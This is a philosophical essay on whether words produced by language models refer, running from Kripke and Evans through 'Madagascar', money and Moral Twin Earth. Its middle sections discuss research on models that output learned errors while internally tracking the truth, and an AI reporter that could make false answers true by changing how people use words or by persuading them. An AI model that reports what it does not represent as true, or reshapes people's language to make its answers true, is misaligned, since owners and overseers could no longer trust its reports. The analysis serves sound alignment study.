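Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, had already questioned the second premise. Two teams might build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

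Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose revising the theories of reference. Philosophers developed these theories by studying people, so the theories may mention beliefs and intentions only because people have them. Cappelen and Dever remove such human details. In their version of Evans's theory, a name used by an AI system can refer to an object just because that object is the dominant source of a body of information the system received in training.

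Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a dominant cause is enough for reference, because everything has causes but few things represent what caused them. They also object that the view goes wrong for names that millions of people share. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned under "Muhammad", the view implies that a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score is naming the boxer. This objection is weaker if the model uses context to distinguish between people named Muhammad.

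The choice of theory makes a practical difference. Suppose that nearly all of a model's training texts credited Peano with Gödel's theorem and included little else about him. The article about designers' intentions holds that ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions, so on that view "Peano" should refer to whoever proved the theorem.

| View | What connects the name to a person | Whom the model's "Peano" names |
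|---|---|---|
| Koch, following Kripke | Training continues people's use of the name | Peano |
| Cappelen and Dever, following Evans | Main source of the information | Perhaps Gödel |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Designers' purposes, plus a description that fits | Probably Gödel |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | An intention, which the model lacks | Nobody |

This model is in Luke's position, and only the first row matches the verdict that seemed right about Luke. That verdict is evidence for Koch's theory. Developers also have a reason to hope that Koch is right, though this reason isn't evidence for the theory. If the name referred to Gödel, the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would be true when the model produced it, and a reader who took it to be about Peano would form a false belief.

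### Marion Starlight

A model can also use a name that nobody has used before. To address this case, Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view that language models are more like libraries or photocopiers than like speakers. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because the marks trace back to the biographer's. A program that picks single words at random from human texts also produces words that refer, although any sentence they formed would be a fluke. On this account, modern models can produce whole new sentences with a borrowed meaning because they are sensitive to whether their training text was intelligible, and they would have produced gibberish if trained on gibberish.

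Then Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre. But presumably no earlier text called him Marion Starlight, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference. In a purer version, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that the things named are new as well. (They assumed that models could do this and didn't test it.)

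They argue as follows:

1. The invented name refers to someone.
2. It can't owe its reference to earlier uses of the name.
3. The intentions of the people who train, design, prompt or read the model don't explain it well either. If the same prompt had come from a random text generator, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
4. The simplest explanation of what the model writes is that it intends the name for Robespierre.
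5. According to *interpretationism*, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have intentions, at least for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence. Many philosophers reject interpretationism. Someone who prefers the comparison with libraries could also reject the first premise, but would then have to treat apparently meaningful text as meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald think that person's best option is to say that readers supply the reference, as Cappelen and Dever have also suggested, but then it is hard to explain why the same marks mean nothing when the wind makes them in sand.

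A more modest explanation is that a description fixes the name's reference. Kripke allowed this, as with "Neptune", and Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce a name this way. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the text around it, and the words in that text would have inherited their reference in the usual way.

However, the text may not be enough to identify one person. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined with him. The paranoia only hints at Robespierre. If the model had settled on one of the two men before it began to write, it was presumably describing him. If it hadn't, there may have been no fact about whom the name referred to until more of the text existed. Finding out which happened would require looking for a variable inside the model.

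### One sentence from three variables

Rhee accepts that a causal chain can connect a word to its referent but thinks this leaves out how a model uses the connection. He proposes the *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections through which people converge on the same thing. The profile of "Paris" includes being the capital of France and being a different place from Paris, Texas. People leave traces of these profiles in text, and training turns the traces into patterns spread over many of a model's numbers. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, and regards the evidence from inside networks as indirect.

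A follower of Kripke would deny that the profile determines the referent, because Luke's profile of Peano fits Gödel. The two views are compatible if history determines what a word names and the profile determines how the model uses it. A word can then name one thing while the state that produces it tracks another.

Suppose that Koch is right and a chatbot's "diamond" refers to diamonds. A thief has replaced the diamond in a vault with cubic zirconia, and the guards haven't noticed. A chatbot that has read their reports repeats their error and writes, "The stone in the vault is a diamond." This sentence is false because "diamond" refers to diamonds and the stone isn't one. But the variable inside the chatbot that led it to write the sentence could be tracking what the stone is made of, what the guards believe, or which word usually comes next in such reports. We could tell these apart by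 changing one at a time and seeing whether the chatbot still calls the stone a diamond.

| Change | Variable tracks the stone | Variable tracks the guards' belief | Variable tracks wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot alone sees a heat-probe result showing zirconia | no | yes | yes |
| The guards come to suspect a swap, on a rumour the chatbot knows to be baseless | yes | no | yes |
| The reports say "item 14" instead of "the diamond" | yes | yes | no |

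In the first column, bad information caused the original error, and better information corrects it. In the other two columns, more evidence about the stone changes nothing. A theory of reference can't distinguish the three cases, because the word "diamond" has the same history in all of them.

Koch's account even gives a reason to expect a mismatch. On that account, training preserves reference because the model learns to use words as people do, and people say "diamond" when they *believe* they are looking at one. If 970 of 1,000 texts credit Peano with the incompleteness theorem and 30 credit Gödel, a model that predicts such texts well will give "Peano" a probability of about 0.97, even if the 30 contain enough detail for it to work out who really proved the theorem. In learning to use "Peano" as people do, the model therefore picks up their mistake about him along with the name's reference.

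Mallen and colleagues' quirky models show that a mismatch of this kind is possible, because they accepted Bob's wrong sums while mostly representing the right answers. The numerals in the prompts still referred to the same numbers, so knowing their reference would not reveal that the models' answers differed from what the models represented as true. If a chatbot has learned its errors from ordinary text, nobody has planted them, and researchers would have to look for both variables without knowing beforehand that there were two.

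Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right and the words a model produces mean nothing, one of its variables can still track diamonds. Developers could use the test with swapped stones to find a variable that changes with the real lattice, and wire it to a lamp that lights up when the diamond is present. The lamp has no intentions, but its installers have decided what it means. The makers of a reporter can probably decide what its "yes" and "no" refer to in the same way, but they can't decide what its variables track. A thermostat beside a radiator displays a figure for the room, but its sensor measures the air next to the radiator, and someone has to move the sensor to correct the figure.

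## Madagascar: how reference could shift when people learn about the world through AI

Developers can't decide what the words in people's questions refer to, and a name can come to refer to something new without anyone intending it. In 1973 Gareth Evans used such shifts to argue against the causal theory, and his best-known example was "Madagascar".

### From Mogadishu to the island

Evans took the story from a history of place names by Isaac Taylor, which Michaelson (2022) quotes in *The Vagaries of Reference*. Taylor wrote in 1898 that Marco Polo had misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and so applied a corrupt form of the name for part of the African mainland to Madagascar.

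The real history is messier. *Notes on Marco Polo* concludes that Polo's "Madeigascar" is a garbled form of Mogadishu, the city on the Somali coast, and that his description fits Mogadishu and can't fit the island. Polo was repeating what people told him on the way from India to Hormuz. He did call the place an island, but he said the same of Zanzibar, by which he meant a long stretch of mainland. (The Arabic word *jazirah* can mean either an island or a peninsula.)

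European mapmakers then drew a large island off East Africa and labelled it "Madagascar". According to Michaelson, the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon the real island around 1500, and his crew at first called it Saint Lawrence. Someone later gave it the name from the maps. John Burgess's *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. So Kripke was wrong to write that Polo applied the name to an island. Whoever gave the real island that name may have known that it already had another, but presumably didn't know that "Madagascar" belonged to Mogadishu.

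Evans's objection still holds after these corrections. If everyone who passed the name on intended to use it as the previous speaker had, the chain leads back from a modern speaker to Mogadishu. On a pure chain theory, someone who says that lemurs live in Madagascar would then be saying something false about a Somali city.

Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, describes a simpler case of Evans's. Two mothers name their babies, and then somebody accidentally swaps the babies. The man everyone calls Jack is not the baby whose mother chose that name, but the name surely refers to him now. Evans thought the causal theory went wrong by using one mechanism to explain how a name gets its reference and another to explain how it keeps it. In his view, whatever gives a word its meaning has to keep working for as long as people use the word.

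A causal theorist could require each speaker to *succeed* in keeping the old reference. Michael Dummett pointed out that the theory would then be true but empty, since a chain of successes preserves the reference by definition. Kripke answered that speakers can have conflicting intentions. Someone sees Jones raking leaves, takes him for Smith and says, "Smith is raking leaves." She intends to use "Smith" for Smith, but also to talk about the man with the rake. If a whole community makes the same mistake often enough, the second intention can become a habit that overrides the first, and we should no longer trace the chain back past that point. Kripke admitted that this was vague, and Noonan thinks that opponents of descriptivism still have no obvious solution.

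### Counting groundings

Devitt's solution relies on the later direct uses of a name that he calls groundings. *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt 2025) explains that a name's reference changes when the pattern of its groundings changes. Michaelson illustrates this by supposing, for simplicity, that Dias's crew called the island "Madagascar" as soon as they saw it. Their use of the name then drew on two thoughts, one about the mainland, which came with the name they had learned, and one about the island in front of them. Each such use weakens the name's link to the mainland. For a period the name does not definitely refer to either place, and after enough of these uses it refers to the island.

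Michaelson objects that this requires a "voting scheme" to set how much to discount old uses and how much extra weight to give uses by people who can see the thing. Names become unstable if recent sightings count for a lot, but if they count for little, the sailors could live on the island for months and still be saying false things about the mainland whenever they said "Madagascar".

On Michaelson's own proposal, *Futurism*, later events determine what an earlier use counts as. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat singing only because other singers took up the style. Similarly, Dias's first use of "Madagascar" for the island was an unintended baptism, rather than a mere mistake, because people went on using the name that way. Futurism avoids the voting, but Michaelson concedes that it leaves open when the old practice ends.

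Philosophers have studied the same kind of change in a single person. In *slow switching* cases, which Tyler Burge discussed in 1988, someone moves to Twin Earth without knowing it. On her first morning she points at a glass of XYZ and says "That's water." The usual judgement is that she is wrong, because her word still refers to H2O. After she has spent many years drinking XYZ and talking to people whose word refers to it, her word refers to XYZ too, and the same sentence is true. She never notices a difference, so she couldn't discover the change by asking herself what she means.

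Putnam's *brain in a vat* is a more extreme case. He imagined brains that have always floated in a vat, with a computer supplying all their experiences. Their use of "tree" has no causal connection to trees. Putnam suggested that their word might refer to whatever features of the program regularly cause their experiences of trees. If so, a brain that thinks "there is a tree in front of me" may be right. But this depends on the brains always having been in the vat. A brain removed from a skull last night has had a lifetime of contact with trees, and is in the same position as the traveller on her first morning.

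### Twelve and a half years

Suppose people come to learn about diamonds mainly from an AI that watches vaults and shop windows and reports what is in them. According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, kind terms, like names, can be grounded again after they are introduced, so the reference of "diamond" could in principle shift as that of "Madagascar" did.

Say there have been 10,000 direct groundings, in which someone looked at a stone and called it a diamond. Each year adds 100 more, along with 900 occasions when someone uses the word on the strength of an AI report. After *t* years there are 10,000 + 100*t* direct groundings and 900*t* AI-mediated ones. The two are equal when

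10,000 + 100*t* = 900*t*, so *t* = 12.5

At that point there are 11,250 of each, and from then on the AI-mediated groundings are in the majority. This assumes that they all count equally. Michaelson's complaint about voting schemes is easy to appreciate once we vary the weights:

| How the groundings count | When AI-mediated ones become the majority |
|---|---|
| All equally | After 12.5 years |
| All equally, but each loses 10% of its weight every year | During the eighth year |
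| A direct one counts as two | After about 29 years |
| A direct one counts as nine or more | Never |
| AI-mediated ones don't count | Never |

Devitt would probably choose the last row, at least for written reports. He holds that a speaker can ground a word in a thing only if the thing is, or has been, the focus of her perception. Michaelson infers that, on Devitt's view, Polo couldn't have begun the shift to the island, because he never saw it. Someone who reads "the diamond is in the vault" hasn't seen a diamond either. She is borrowing the word from the report, if a machine's words refer to anything. The case is harder to classify if the AI shows her a picture, because we could say that she is looking at the diamond through the screen or that she is looking only at the screen.

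Even if every report counts, a majority of AI-mediated groundings doesn't mean that the word has shifted, because reference depends on what the groundings lead back to. If 95% of the reports are right, 855 of the 900 each year lead back to a real diamond. After 12.5 years, about 97.5% of all the groundings, old and new, lead back to diamonds.

The rival candidate for what "diamond" refers to is "looks like a diamond on screen". It fits all 900 reports each year, including the 45 wrong ones, but none of the direct groundings. Diamonds fit 955 groundings a year and start 10,000 ahead, so the screen image never catches up. If only 80% of the reports were right, diamonds would fit 820 groundings a year, and the image would gain 80 a year and catch up after 125 years. This simple count favors the image because it leaves out the fact that the image usually appears only because a diamond is there.

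### Could "yes, it is there" become true?

The reference of "diamond" could shift if people learned about diamonds only through an AI. Suppose thieves emptied every vault long ago, the AI has shown convincing pictures ever since, and nobody alive has handled a diamond. With respect to diamonds, these people are close to being brains in a vat. Their word "diamond" might refer to a kind of image, and the AI's answer "yes, it is there" would then be true even though the vault is empty.

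The word "folder" has already changed in a similar way, without causing harm. Someone who has only used folders on a computer can correctly say that a letter is in the folder, even though there is no cardboard. But people gave the word this second use openly, and it didn't replace the first.

In the diamond case, the AI would keep giving the same false answer until it became true, with no change in the vault. The causal standard would then select the variable for the image, and a reporter that had been wrong for decades would count as a direct translator. This is a serious defect in the standard. Because the standard counts later uses of a word, a system with enough influence over how people encounter the things they talk about could make its answers true by changing the language, which would not help a vault owner who wanted to keep a stone.

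The retraction test can help distinguish a completed shift in reference from a long-standing mistake. People who are told that "Madagascar" once named Mogadishu will go on using it for the island, but the owner will call the police if she is told that her vault has been empty for fifty years. As long as she and most other people would react that way, it seems that "diamond" still refers to diamonds and that the reports were false. The test should give the same result for a swapped stone with its own name, though not for the swapped babies. A museum that found a replica in its case would say that the famous diamond was missing, no matter how many visitors had pointed at the replica and used the diamond's name.

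### Intentions, experts and telescopes

People's intention to go on using "diamond" as earlier speakers did does not guarantee that it will keep its reference. Polo apparently meant to follow local usage too, and his intention didn't prevent the shift. Devitt (2021) gives such intentions no role in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, which holds that a speaker's ability to use a borrowed name only has to have the right causal history. If that history comes to lead mostly to something else, intending to keep the old reference won't restore it.

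Experts offer better protection. Gemmologists still handle stones, and on Putnam's division of linguistic labour the 100 direct groundings a year could outweigh any number of reports. But the experts' knowledge has to reach everyone else. The people of Mogadishu presumably always knew where they lived, and Arabic writers in Polo's time had quite different names for the island. Yet none of them was correcting European maps, so the name "Madagascar" still shifted. Gemmologists may also stop handling stones, and if they begin to grade diamonds from the AI's images, their uses of "diamond" become AI-mediated too.

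A third reply is that learning from an AI's report is like using any other instrument. Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope, and nobody concludes that "Neptune" refers to a spot of light in an eyepiece. Whether the comparison holds depends on Lewis's test for seeing. If the AI would have reported an empty vault whenever the vault was empty, its reports trace back to diamonds and strengthen the old reference of "diamond". If it would have shown a diamond regardless, the comparison fails, because the AI is more like a telescope with a picture of a planet stuck over the lens.

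The guarded diamond falls between these cases, because the reports there fail only under skilled tampering. Nearly all the groundings still lead to real diamonds, so when a thief fools the system, its "yes" is false, and no change of meaning makes it true. Such a change becomes a real possibility only when almost all the reports have long been disconnected from real diamonds.

### What studies of word use have measured

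Language models may already have affected which words people use. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of unscripted talk from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "surpass". Of the 20 such words that occurred, 14 became more common and six became less common. The overall rise was moderate but statistically significant, while a set of synonyms showed no significant change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise.

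In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for cause and effect. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using other words whose frequency had changed in the same way before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate in the second year. It later fell to 15% below, perhaps because people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing.

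They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Players used the chatbot's word in 61% of their own descriptions and the other word in 17%. After a three-minute break, with new pictures and no chatbot, the figures were 58% and 23%. This is good evidence that a short conversation with a chatbot can change someone's choice of words. But the players were choosing between two names for the same pictured object, so a switch from "cup" to "mug" doesn't show that either word had begun to refer to anything new.

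Research on written language comes a little closer to measuring changes in meaning. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication*, studied 37,760 papers on language technology and measured the contexts in which words appear as well as their frequency. "Ensure" narrowed towards the sense "guarantee", usually with the quality of some research as its object. "Utilize" broadened from "use to the fullest potential" to plain "use". Both are partial shifts in sense. In the cluster of sentences that illustrates the newer use of "utilize", 56% came from the later period, so many authors were already using the word that way before ChatGPT.

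Models can also change what a text claims. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models frequently altered the conclusion of a person's essay, even when asked only to correct the grammar. That is a reason to check the edits, but it doesn't show that reference has shifted, because an essay's conclusion can change while its words still refer to the same things. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) cautions that detecting AI-generated text doesn't by itself show whether human language is changing.

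These studies show changes in frequency and some changes in sense, but none in reference. They also couldn't have detected a shift like the one on Twin Earth, where "water" could refer to something different but keep the same frequency and neighbouring words. To find a shift in "diamond", researchers would have to ask people about cases where the image doesn't match what is in the vault. They could compare people who learn about diamonds mostly from AI with people who handle them, and see whether both groups withdraw "it is there" when they learn that the vault is empty.

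### Fixing reference to a date

Developers could rule out the problem by stipulating that every word be translated according to its uses before some date, such as 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nothing an AI did after that date could change what counted as a diamond, which is what Arbital asked for.

But an early date preserves references that people have since abandoned for good reasons. If the date were 1300, a question about ferries to Madagascar would be about Mogadishu. If it were 1956, the samples would not settle whether laboratory-grown stones count as diamonds. Even a recent date blocks later decisions of the same kind, including ones that people make openly and would defend.

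New words are a worse problem because they have no earlier uses. Anderson and colleagues mention "Omicron" as a word whose use rose suddenly, with an obvious cause in world events. If developers had fixed all words to their uses before January 2021, a question a year later about how fast Omicron was spreading would have been about a Greek letter. Each new word would need its own date, late enough for people to have used it directly several times. That might work for a virus that laboratories can isolate, but not for a material that an AI discovers, names and handles without people ever examining a sample. The material's name would have to get its reference from a description, as "Neptune" may have done.

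A cutoff date may also fail to settle what earlier uses of a name referred to. If Michaelson is right about names, what Dias meant by "Madagascar" depended partly on how other people later used the name, and a cutoff would exclude those later uses.

A less rigid rule than a cutoff date would admit new samples, but only under certain conditions. A later use would count only if someone had examined the thing itself, or if the use would pass the retraction test. This rule would admit laboratory-grown diamonds and exclude images of empty vaults. It would work only if people kept opening some of the vaults and testing the stones, since otherwise nobody could tell the speaker how the report had come about.

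## Chair, money and good: words whose causal history settles little

Diamonds and the island of Madagascar would be what they are even if nobody had named them, but banknotes are money only while people agree that they are. Many of the questions people most want an AI to answer also depend in some way on human minds, including whether a group of people is safe and whether they agreed to what happened to them. The causal standard has trouble with "chair", "money" and "good" mostly at its second step, which is to find what the founding samples share.

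### Pencils that turn out to be alive

Putnam thought that his account of "water" also covered most other nouns, including "pencil" and "chair". He borrowed a story from the philosopher Rogers Albritton in which people cut pencils open, find nerves and organs inside, and later watch the pencils spawn. In the story, all pencils have always been like this. Putnam thought we could then say that pencils had turned out to be organisms, so being an *artifact*, something made on purpose, can't be part of what "pencil" means. He concluded that "pencil", like "water", names whatever has the same nature as the normal local examples. He made an exception for words like "hunter", which just means someone who hunts.

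If pencils grew and bred, they would share a hidden nature, so it would be no surprise if "pencil" referred in the same way as "tiger". But *Pencils Have a Point* (Marconi, 2013) reports the philosopher Stephen Schwartz's objection that nothing in a real pencil or chair plays the part that molecular structure plays in water. Chairs can be oak, steel or foam, so "the same nature as these" doesn't pick out anything in particular.

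Schwartz also asked what people would do if all their pencils turned out to be alien spying devices that had only seemed to write. They would still want something to write with. If they put graphite into wooden cylinders, Schwartz thinks, they would call the new objects real pencils because they fit the description, and call the old ones impostors. Marconi says this is because we can make things that fit our description of a pencil. If cats turned out to be robots, nobody could make a genuine cat to take over the name.

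Marconi adds that a pencil has a *point*, meaning a role in people's lives. Someone could know that pencils leave graphite on paper, and that people make and use them for this, without knowing that people often choose a pencil so they can rub something out if they change their minds. Studying the pencil wouldn't reveal this. An AI that modelled every atom in an office but none of the people's thoughts would have trouble translating "pencil".

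### What the maker had in mind

Even if chairs share no inner nature, they may share something in how they came about. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, first rejects the idea that they share a function. A broken screwdriver is still a screwdriver, and a metal snow-coaster shaped like a wok isn't a wok. Intended use is a better criterion, but it excludes a chair made purely for show.

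The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that a chair is anything that someone successfully makes with the intention that it belong to the same kind as earlier chairs. Thomasson objects that the maker of the first knife had no earlier knives to copy, and that separate cultures could all invent knives. Nor is it enough to intend to make "one of those". In an example of Bloom's, a madman who makes a tiny pile of dirt and declares it a chair has not made a chair. On Thomasson's own account, something is a chair only if:

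1. its maker had a substantive idea of what a chair is;
2. that idea largely matched the idea of some group of earlier makers, if there were any;
3. the maker set out to give the object the relevant features and largely succeeded.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because makers' ideas change gradually and Thomasson doesn't want to say exactly where one kind ends and another begins. "Knickers", for example, once named men's loose breeches and came to name women's underwear through a series of small changes.

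Under the causal standard, step 1 may therefore lead back to several independent origins. Step 2 finds an idea that makers shared, and step 3 needs one variable for what the maker had in mind and another for how the object turned out. Everyone in 1750 was ignorant of the composition of water, but makers can't all be ignorant of what counts as the kind of thing they make. Other people can be ignorant of what counts as a toaster and still use the word for whatever is of the same kind as these samples. A reporter could do the same, but it would have to find a state of somebody's mind behind the samples.

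The three conditions also exclude a rock that the wind has worn into a comfortable seat. Excluding it may be correct for the word "chair", but the conditions are a poor guide for a reporter when the person asking only wants to know whether a visitor can sit down.

### When a belief is part of the referent

For money, one maker's idea isn't enough. Thomasson starts from the philosopher John Searle's view that money exists because people collectively accept a rule, for example that bills from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States. More generally, for a concrete institutional kind *K*:

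*x* is *K* ⇔ there are conditions *C* such that people collectively accept that anything meeting *C* is *K*, and *x* meets *C*

The right-hand side has two parts, and a thing can fail either of them. Every shopkeeper in town may take a forged bill for money, but it isn't money, because the rule they accept is about who issued the bill. A genuine bill stops being money if people give up the rule, even though the paper hasn't changed. Suppose a vault is supposed to hold cash, and an AI has to say whether it does:

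| What is in the vault | Do viewers believe it is money? | Do people accept the rule? | Did the issuer print the notes? | Is it money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine notes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Good forgeries | yes | yes | no | no |
| Genuine notes that viewers take for forgeries | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Old notes, after people have dropped the rule without the viewers hearing of it | yes | no | yes | no |

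The viewers' belief gives the right answer only in the first row. The variable that matches "money" combines the third and fourth columns, and the third represents human beliefs. The proposed penalty on any reporter that relies on what people think would therefore count against the correct translation of "money", although it made sense for diamonds. Developers would have to penalise reliance on the beliefs of whoever is judging the scene but allow reliance on the beliefs of the society that uses the notes.

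A society therefore can't be wrong about the conditions it accepts as sufficient for being money, though it can be wrong about much else, such as why those conditions hold. Thomasson mentions people who believe that God established their king, when only their own acceptance did. A purely causal theory can't explain how people refer to their own money, because there is no money to refer to until they have accepted a rule about what counts as money, though it can explain how a foreigner refers to that money, by pointing at a pile of dollar bills and introducing a word for whatever has the same institutional features.

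An AI could also make "this is money" true by changing people's minds. If it persuaded a town to accept its tokens as payment, the tokens would be money there. An AI's ability to make its own answers true was a defect in the standard when the word was "diamond", but with "money" it follows from what money is. The townspeople might still object to how the AI persuaded them.

### Arthritis, parents and recessions

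Other social words, such as Thomasson's examples "recession" and "racism", name things that depend on minds but not on anyone's beliefs about those things. A recession depends on what people think about money and transactions, but it can begin before anyone believes it has, and a society can be racist without having the idea of racism. A variable for whether people *think* there is a recession would therefore be the wrong match for "recession", just as a variable for whether people think something is a diamond would be the wrong match for "diamond".

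In the 2000s the philosopher Sally Haslanger argued that people can use a social word successfully while misunderstanding what it names. When a school invites "parents" to a meeting, the staff may say the word means mothers and fathers, but in practice they welcome whoever looks after the child, including a grandmother or a guardian. Haslanger distinguishes the concept people think they are using from the one their practice follows. She makes a similar argument about race. Many speakers wrongly believed that racial words named groups with different biological natures, but Haslanger thinks the words can still name groups that societies have marked out by supposed ancestry and treated as higher or lower.

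The causal theory allows for this, since people were also wrong about water. But anyone who thinks the biological theory was essential to these words can reply that the words name nothing, like "phlogiston". The history of use alone doesn't settle whether people were wrong about what the words name or wrong to think they name anything.

Tyler Burge's best-known example, from 1979, is a patient who has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and inner life, in a community where doctors also apply "arthritis" to certain other ailments, including the one in his thigh. What he says there could be true. He has a false belief about arthritis in the first community, but in the second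 he has no beliefs about arthritis at all, only about the wider condition the word covers there.

Burge's story requires a difference only in how doctors use the word "arthritis", whereas Twin Earth had a different liquid in its lakes. This matters for step 2, because inflamed joints have several causes and may share no hidden nature. Putnam noted that the standard cases of some diseases have only a cluster of symptoms in common. If the patient asks an AI whether his arthritis has reached his thigh, a variable built from his own idea of arthritis would give "yes". A reporter should follow the doctors and answer "no", then tell him what is wrong with his thigh.

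These words are relevant to an objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, who argued that a chatbot's "Peano" can refer to Peano. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept a version of that conclusion for a narrow class of words such as names. But they point out that every word has a causal history, including "democracy" and "love", and that not all of these histories lead back to the objects or events in the world that externalists favour. They think "love" leads back to concepts, which organise what people know, feel and do.

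Mandelkern and Linzen discussed only names and natural-kind words, so the objection limits their argument without refuting it. The objection's positive claim seems too strong for "democracy". A foreigner can refer to dollars even though dollars depend on other people's beliefs, and an outsider could refer to a system of government in the same way. "Love" is a better example for Baggio and Murphy. Love has no issuer and no agreed rule, and two people who know everything a couple did and felt may still disagree about whether it was love.

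### Boyd's theory of "good"

Some philosophers think that moral words name natural properties, which are part of the world science studies, just as being H2O is. The words don't need scientific definitions, since "water" doesn't mean "H2O" either. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes the simplest causal version of this view, which treats "right" like one of Kripke's names, first given to something and then passed from speaker to speaker. But nobody can say when that first naming took place or what was present at it.

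Richard Boyd's 1988 theory of reference, which he meant to cover both scientific and moral words, does not require an initial act of naming. Horgan and Timmons (1996) quote it in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. Roughly, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. These mechanisms may include ways of recognising easy cases, the passing on of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. When they are in place, the property *regulates* the use of the term. David Brink, who holds a related view, suggested that moral properties are those that bear on human survival and flourishing, including people's basic needs, wants and distinctively human capacities.

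Suppose we collect 100 common claims about what is good from the year 1700 and 100 from today. Of the old claims, 60 are true if "good" means what helps people flourish, and 70 are true if it means what pleases the powerful. For the new claims, the figures are 75 and 50. If the change came about because people noticed what was harming them and revised their views, Boyd's theory supports the first meaning, even though the second fit more of the claims from 1700. The theory therefore allows that people can be wrong about morality for a long time, which is an advantage over choosing whichever variable best fits past use. An AI with a good enough world model could also apply the theory by scoring the candidates and tracing why people changed their minds. But the result would depend on which claims were sampled, and the scores of two properties might both have improved.

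### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons attribute to Boyd the view that each moral term rigidly designates the one natural property that regulates how humans use it. They object with a story that varies Putnam's Twin Earth. Dowell (2014) quotes their story at length in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*.

Moral Twin Earth has the same geography and natural surroundings as Earth. Its people use the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, persons and institutions, and to reason about well-being. They are normally disposed to act on the resulting judgements, and they usually treat them as more important than anything else. But the natural properties that regulate their moral words are different from the ones that regulate ours. As Elliott and Isserow describe the story in *Moral Kombat*, our morality might be essentially consequentialist, judging actions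 by their results, while theirs gives more weight to duties, though the two overlap a good deal.

Suppose someone has promised to visit a friend but could do slightly more good elsewhere. A visitor from Earth says breaking the promise is right, and a local says it isn't.

1. If a moral word names the property that regulates its use, the visitor's "right" names one property and the local's "right" names another.
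2. The visitor is then saying that the action has the first property, and the local is saying that it lacks the second.
3. Both statements can be true, so the two people don't contradict each other.
4. But they do seem to disagree, and about what is right, not about what a word means.
5. So moral words don't get their reference in this way.

When people on Earth and Twin Earth call different liquids "water", it seems natural to say that they mean different things. Horgan and Timmons think that with moral words like "good", it is more natural to say that the two groups mean the same thing and disagree. They call a theory *chauvinistic* if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's use that real disagreements disappear. Boyd and Brink wanted morality to be objective, but on this argument their theory of reference makes them relativists. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin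 Earth*, many philosophers think the objection is fatal to any theory it applies to.

An AI that followed the causal standard would translate "right" into one variable for the visitor and another for the local, then tell both that they were correct. The same difficulty can arise on a single planet. *Normative realism* points out that deep disagreement about how to apply moral words suggests that different speakers may not be picking out the same property. If so, the standard could imply that people who have argued for centuries about punishment were talking about different things.

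### Can the theory survive?

David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) offers three replies. First, the story leaves too much out, and loses its force when someone fills in the details. Second, if we take its stipulations seriously, we have reason to revise our first reaction. Third, a realist could say that moral judgements describe natural properties while the last "ought" before someone acts expresses an attitude, so the two communities still conflict over what to do. Other philosophers accept that the communities don't really disagree, and *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (Rubin 2014) examines that response.

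Elliott and Isserow hold that real disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes and doesn't require shared meanings. For comparison, they describe a planet where people call an action "right" only if it involves serious cardiovascular exercise, and say that "obligatory" actions promote fat loss. We would conclude that those people were talking about fitness. We hear a moral disagreement in the original story partly because moral words play such similar roles in both societies. If this is right, the causal standard could be correct about what each word names, but a translation that conveyed only this would leave out what the two sides were arguing about.

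Dowell grants that people sense a disagreement but denies that this is evidence about what moral words mean. Putnam asked English speakers to apply their own word to a new liquid, whereas in Moral Twin Earth they must judge whether a word in a language they don't speak means the same as one of theirs. Being able to use a word doesn't give anyone that skill. Children use moral words competently at an early age, and it would be strange if that required a field linguist's skills. A blind child may know water by its taste and feel, and by its presence in bathtubs and sippy cups. Her way of recognising it could fail almost anywhere else, but she can use "water" to communicate, which is the ability a theory of meaning is supposed to explain.

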